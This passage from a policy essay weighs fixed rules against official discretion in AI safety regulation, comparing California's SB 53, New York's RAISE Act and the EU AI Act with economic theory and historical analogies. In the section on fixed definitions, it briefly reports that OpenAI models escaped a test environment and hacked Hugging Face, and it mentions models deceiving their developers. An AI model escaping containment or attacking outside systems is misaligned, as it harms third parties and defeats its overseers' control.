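One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build there unless a law forbids it.

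A lab with a finished model is in a similar position. Suppose safeguards would cost it $50 million. The model is worth $500 million to society, but without safeguards it also causes an expected $300 million of harm. An official announces that models without safeguards will not get approval, but the lab skips the safeguards anyway. Once the model is finished, society gains nothing if it is blocked and $200 million if it is released, so the official approves it, as the lab expected. If a law had barred the official from approving models without safeguards, the lab would have paid for them to protect its sales, and society would have gained $450 million.

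In the two-period version of the theory, let *S* be society's welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the lab's earlier and later decisions, and *π*₂ the official's later policy. The best plan satisfies

∂*S*/∂*π*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

An official who waits until the later period to set policy takes *x*₁ as given and so ignores the last term. That term measures how much the expected policy changes the lab's earlier decision and what that change is worth. In the example, it is the value of the safeguards that a credible threat would have produced.

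The official in this example is entirely predictable and faces no lobbying. Safety work falls only because the official is free to change course, so discretion can reduce safety work without any crowding out.

Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone can copy it, but a government that allowed this would get fewer inventions. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities raises a similar problem. Officials may promise not to penalise a lab for reporting that its model can do something dangerous, but once they have the report, restricting the model may be the best response. A lab that expects this has a reason not to run the tests.

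### When it is cheaper to decide in advance

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. With a rule, lawmakers work out what the law requires before people act, as they do when they set a speed limit. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, a court or official works it out afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone interprets or applies it. Rules are therefore cheaper for situations that come up often.

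Suppose a detailed safety test costs $20 million to design and $1 million to apply to each new model. A law that only requires models to be "reasonably safe" costs $2 million to write, but each release then takes $4 million of lawyers', testers' and officials' time. The two approaches cost the same after six releases. If labs release 12 such models a year, the detailed test is cheaper only if technical advances don't make it obsolete within six months.

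Bargaining strengthens the case for rules. A lab usually knows better than officials what a safeguard would cost, and it can exaggerate that cost to get an easier requirement. A standard lets it do this at every release, while a rule lets it do so only when lawmakers are writing or revising the text.

### What a fixed rule can miss

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When California considered an earlier bill, SB 1047, critics warned that a fixed threshold might cover routine models and miss smaller, dangerous ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing that bill.

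The critics seem to have been right. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Epoch AI's public database listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list included no Anthropic models, though the company's Mythos model had already alarmed officials. It may be incomplete, because outsiders have to estimate each model's total.

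Fixed definitions can also miss events. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under the act's text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can count without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official with more discretion could have demanded a report.

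In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues say that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by making labs disclose what they do, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

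Officials with no discretion over individual releases can still have discretion over what a rule covers. The EU's AI Office can add a smaller model to the strictest category. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). In the final act, a state department reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. This gives labs less to lobby officials about, but it makes updates slower.

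### Three laws compared

The table compares the two state laws with the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including the voluntary code of practice that spells them out.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office |
| Main safety work | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
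| Outside evaluators | Disclose any use | Disclose any use | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
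| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Both state laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### California's SB 53

A framework under SB 53 must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic abilities, when it adds safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer decides what the framework says and must then follow it. It can weaken the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act ensures disclosure of intentions but not verified safety measures.

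The act probably requires little extra spending by labs that already had frameworks. Its sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The maximum fine for a violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. California's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year on the act, roughly what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in one quarter.

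SB 53 should make the most difference at the lab that was doing the least safety work, so xAI is a useful test. CSIS counts it among the companies the act would cover. Five months after the act took effect, the Future of Life Institute's experts found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That is a short time in which to build one, but the finding is the closest thing to evidence on whether SB 53 changed safety spending, and it suggests that the act had little effect there.

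The act's start date did not change. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave its effective date as 1 January 2026. The act's future is less certain, because a federal law could override it. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws. California is also adding rules. Newsom had signed further bills by mid-September 2026, including some on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development.

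Companies lobbied heavily while legislators were writing SB 53. GovTech describes a surge of lobbying money late in the session and names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the lobbying weakened the law. Legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and then removed it. They also narrowed the whistleblower protections in late amendments, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The act's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, although older state law still protects others who report violations.

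### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to CSIS, the initial version protected whistleblowers and required outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition. The final act does neither. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

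That ban would have given labs the strongest incentive to invest in safety, because a lab that broke it could have lost a product, not just been fined. It would also have been the hardest provision to apply without dispute, because "unreasonable" is a standard in Kaplow's sense.

A lab that began preparing in June 2025 would have prepared for a law different from the current act. The act's main duties start in January 2027, so it is too early to look for an effect on safety spending, except through any work labs did in advance.

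No published total seems to separate lobbying on the RAISE Act from other lobbying in New York. The campaign against the act also went beyond lobbying. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, chose Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

### The EU AI Act

About 18 models in Epoch AI's database exceeded the EU's threshold in May 2026, while three exceeded the threshold in the American laws. The act's duties for these models are broad, and the code of practice fills in the details. For example, a developer that signs the code must use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

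The larger fines give labs more reason to take these duties seriously. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3 percent fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Outside evaluation would also add spending for a lab that does all its testing itself. But no published figures appear to show how much any lab's safety budget changed after August 2025.

The duties for general-purpose models began on time, but the code explaining them came out in July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties applied. Other deadlines in the act have been less firm. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to as late as December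 2027. The postponement mostly concerns companies other than frontier developers, but a lab could reasonably conclude that the EU's dates are negotiable and wait before spending money to meet the next one.

The technology industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. These totals cover all digital policy, and the share spent on the AI Act is unknown. According to CSIS, companies argued that the code's requirement for outside evaluation went further than the act, and the final version had a somewhat narrower scope.

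### Does lobbying only move to the drafting stage?

The histories of all three laws support the objection that rules shift lobbying to the drafting stage. In California, spending on lobbying also seems to have depended on what was at stake. Google spent $10 million there in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, according to Route Fifty (2026). In 2025 it spent just over $3.5 million lobbying on technology funding and generative AI.

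The main AI bill in 2024 was SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits and banned the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. Pluribus News reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. SB 53, by contrast, mainly required disclosure. Google's spending on the journalism bill explains some of the fall in lobbying spending, but companies would also spend less to fight a law that costs them less. A rule strong enough to raise safety spending would therefore probably attract the most lobbying.

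That lobbying costs less than case-by-case bargaining only if the rule lasts long enough. Suppose a lab spends $10 million lobbying over a new law, or $1 million bargaining over each of four releases a year. The law saves the lab money if it stays unchanged for more than two and a half years. If legislators rewrite it every two years, and the lab lobbies each time, it spends $50 million over a decade, compared with $40 million for bargaining.

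American state laws may not stay settled that long. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says SB 53 ended a years-long lobbying battle and immediately became a target in Washington. Provisions defeated in some states can also return in others. Illinois enacted the mandatory outside audit that California and New York had dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so a lab that defeats a provision in two states may gain little if a third enacts it.

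Even if fixed rules don't reduce total political spending, they may take less time from safety researchers. Lobbyists and lawyers can do much of the work on a bill, but officials deciding whether a lab can release a model want to question the people who tested it. A bill also affects the whole industry, so each lab can leave some of the work to other labs, as in the contest model.

### Random inspections under a known rule

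A rule can be fixed while its enforcement is unpredictable. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) uses this as a natural experiment, matching 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not.

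Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms less likely to survive.

Employers in this system couldn't predict an inspection, but they could read the safety rules beforehand, and lobbying couldn't affect the random selection. However, the comparison workplaces were subject to the same random selection, so the experiment measured the effect of being inspected without showing whether the fear of a surprise inspection also had an effect. Inspectors may also have helped by pointing out hazards that employers had missed.

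An AI regulator could similarly choose at random which of a lab's safety tests to repeat, or which records of its AI agents' work to read. SB 53 does not provide for such inspections. They would be harder to design than workplace safety inspections. Workplace injuries are common enough to count and inspectors know what a safe machine looks like, whereas AI catastrophes would be rare and experts still disagree about which tests would predict them.

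### Requirements that changed during construction

American nuclear plants had to meet detailed written requirements, but regulators kept changing them during construction. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compared the final costs of 75 plants with their builders' first estimates, leaving out interest and inflation.

| Construction began | Plants | Average overrun |
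|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 169% |

Some of the extra money bought additional safety equipment. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, wrote in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements in the 1970s increased the amount of steel needed for a comparable plant by 41 percent and the amount of piping by 50 percent. Builders also had to redo finished work and pay crews to wait for new designs.

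Regulation was only one cause of the rise in nuclear construction costs. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Both changing rules and poor management can increase those expenses. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation.

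Unstable rules can therefore increase safety spending while reducing what each dollar buys. If officials changed their required tests every few months, a lab's safety budget might grow quickly because its engineers kept rebuilding the same evaluation software. The waste should be smaller than a utility's, since changing software usually costs less than moving a pipe, but the engineers would still have less time for new research.

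### Research or paperwork?

Strict rules might also divert researchers into paperwork. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, tested whether the cost of complying with pollution rules affected research in American manufacturing. They compared each industry with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between industries, such as the chemical industry's greater need for both research and pollution control.

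When an industry's compliance costs rose by 10 percent, its research spending later rose by about 1.5 percent. Compliance therefore does not seem to have reduced total research spending. But the researchers found little evidence that higher compliance costs affected patenting. Companies may have spent the extra money on finding ways to comply, which can be useful without producing a patentable invention. The data cover only total research, so they cannot show whether compliance work displaced other projects.

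The direct cost of paperwork is probably small for a large lab. If it employed 40 people at $500,000 each to prepare frameworks, reports and notices for all three laws, it would spend $20 million a year, between 1 and 2 percent of what Anthropic seems to spend on computing power alone for safety research. SB 53 also limits duplication by letting a lab put the required information in the technical document it publishes with a new model. Incident reports are harder to combine because one event could have different deadlines and definitions in California, New York and Brussels.

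Expert time is again scarcer than money. Singer and colleagues wrote their report with an advisory group of specialists. One of the writers and advisers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI. Regulators and labs are hiring from the same small pool of experts, and a law that requires experts to write, check and answer reports will take some of them from other safety work. That can still be a good use of their time if the reports uncover problems, but much less so if nobody has the staff to read them.

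### Why clear criteria matter most

Stability, clear criteria and the absence of bargaining often go together, but these cases separate them to some extent.

| Case | Stable rules | Clear criteria for safety | Bargaining over individual cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplace inspections | Yes | Yes | Little | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| SB 53 | So far | No, mainly for disclosure | Little | No visible rise in safety work |
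| US nuclear plants in the 1970s | No | Detailed but changing | Some | More safety equipment, with much waste |
| Export controls on Anthropic | No | None at first | Yes | Anthropic agreed to more security work |

SB 53 has stayed in place and leaves labs little to bargain over, but it has not visibly increased safety work, probably because it doesn't specify how much a lab must do. Nuclear companies did more safety work even though their rules were unstable. Anthropic was bargaining with officials, but in June 2026, once they had settled on specific conditions, it promised more safety work. Four such different cases can't prove which factor matters most, but they suggest that a specific demand for safety work matters more than stable rules or the absence of bargaining.

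The sums involved support the same conclusion. A law that required every lab to monitor its models as closely as OpenAI now does would raise safety spending by far more than labs could save on lobbyists.

The absence of bargaining comes second. Its main benefit is the one Kydland and Prescott identified, which here means that labs can't count on a waiver. A lab that expects officials to waive a requirement once its model is finished will ignore even the clearest one. Stability matters most for investments that a lab could not reuse if the rules changed, such as a facility built for one agency's tests, and less for research that would be useful under any rule.

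A law can also set clear criteria and still let them change. It could state what a lab must demonstrate before releasing a model, forbid officials from making exceptions, and let an agency revise the tests once a year on a set date. Labs would lobby over every revision, but they could not negotiate over the release of a model they had already built.
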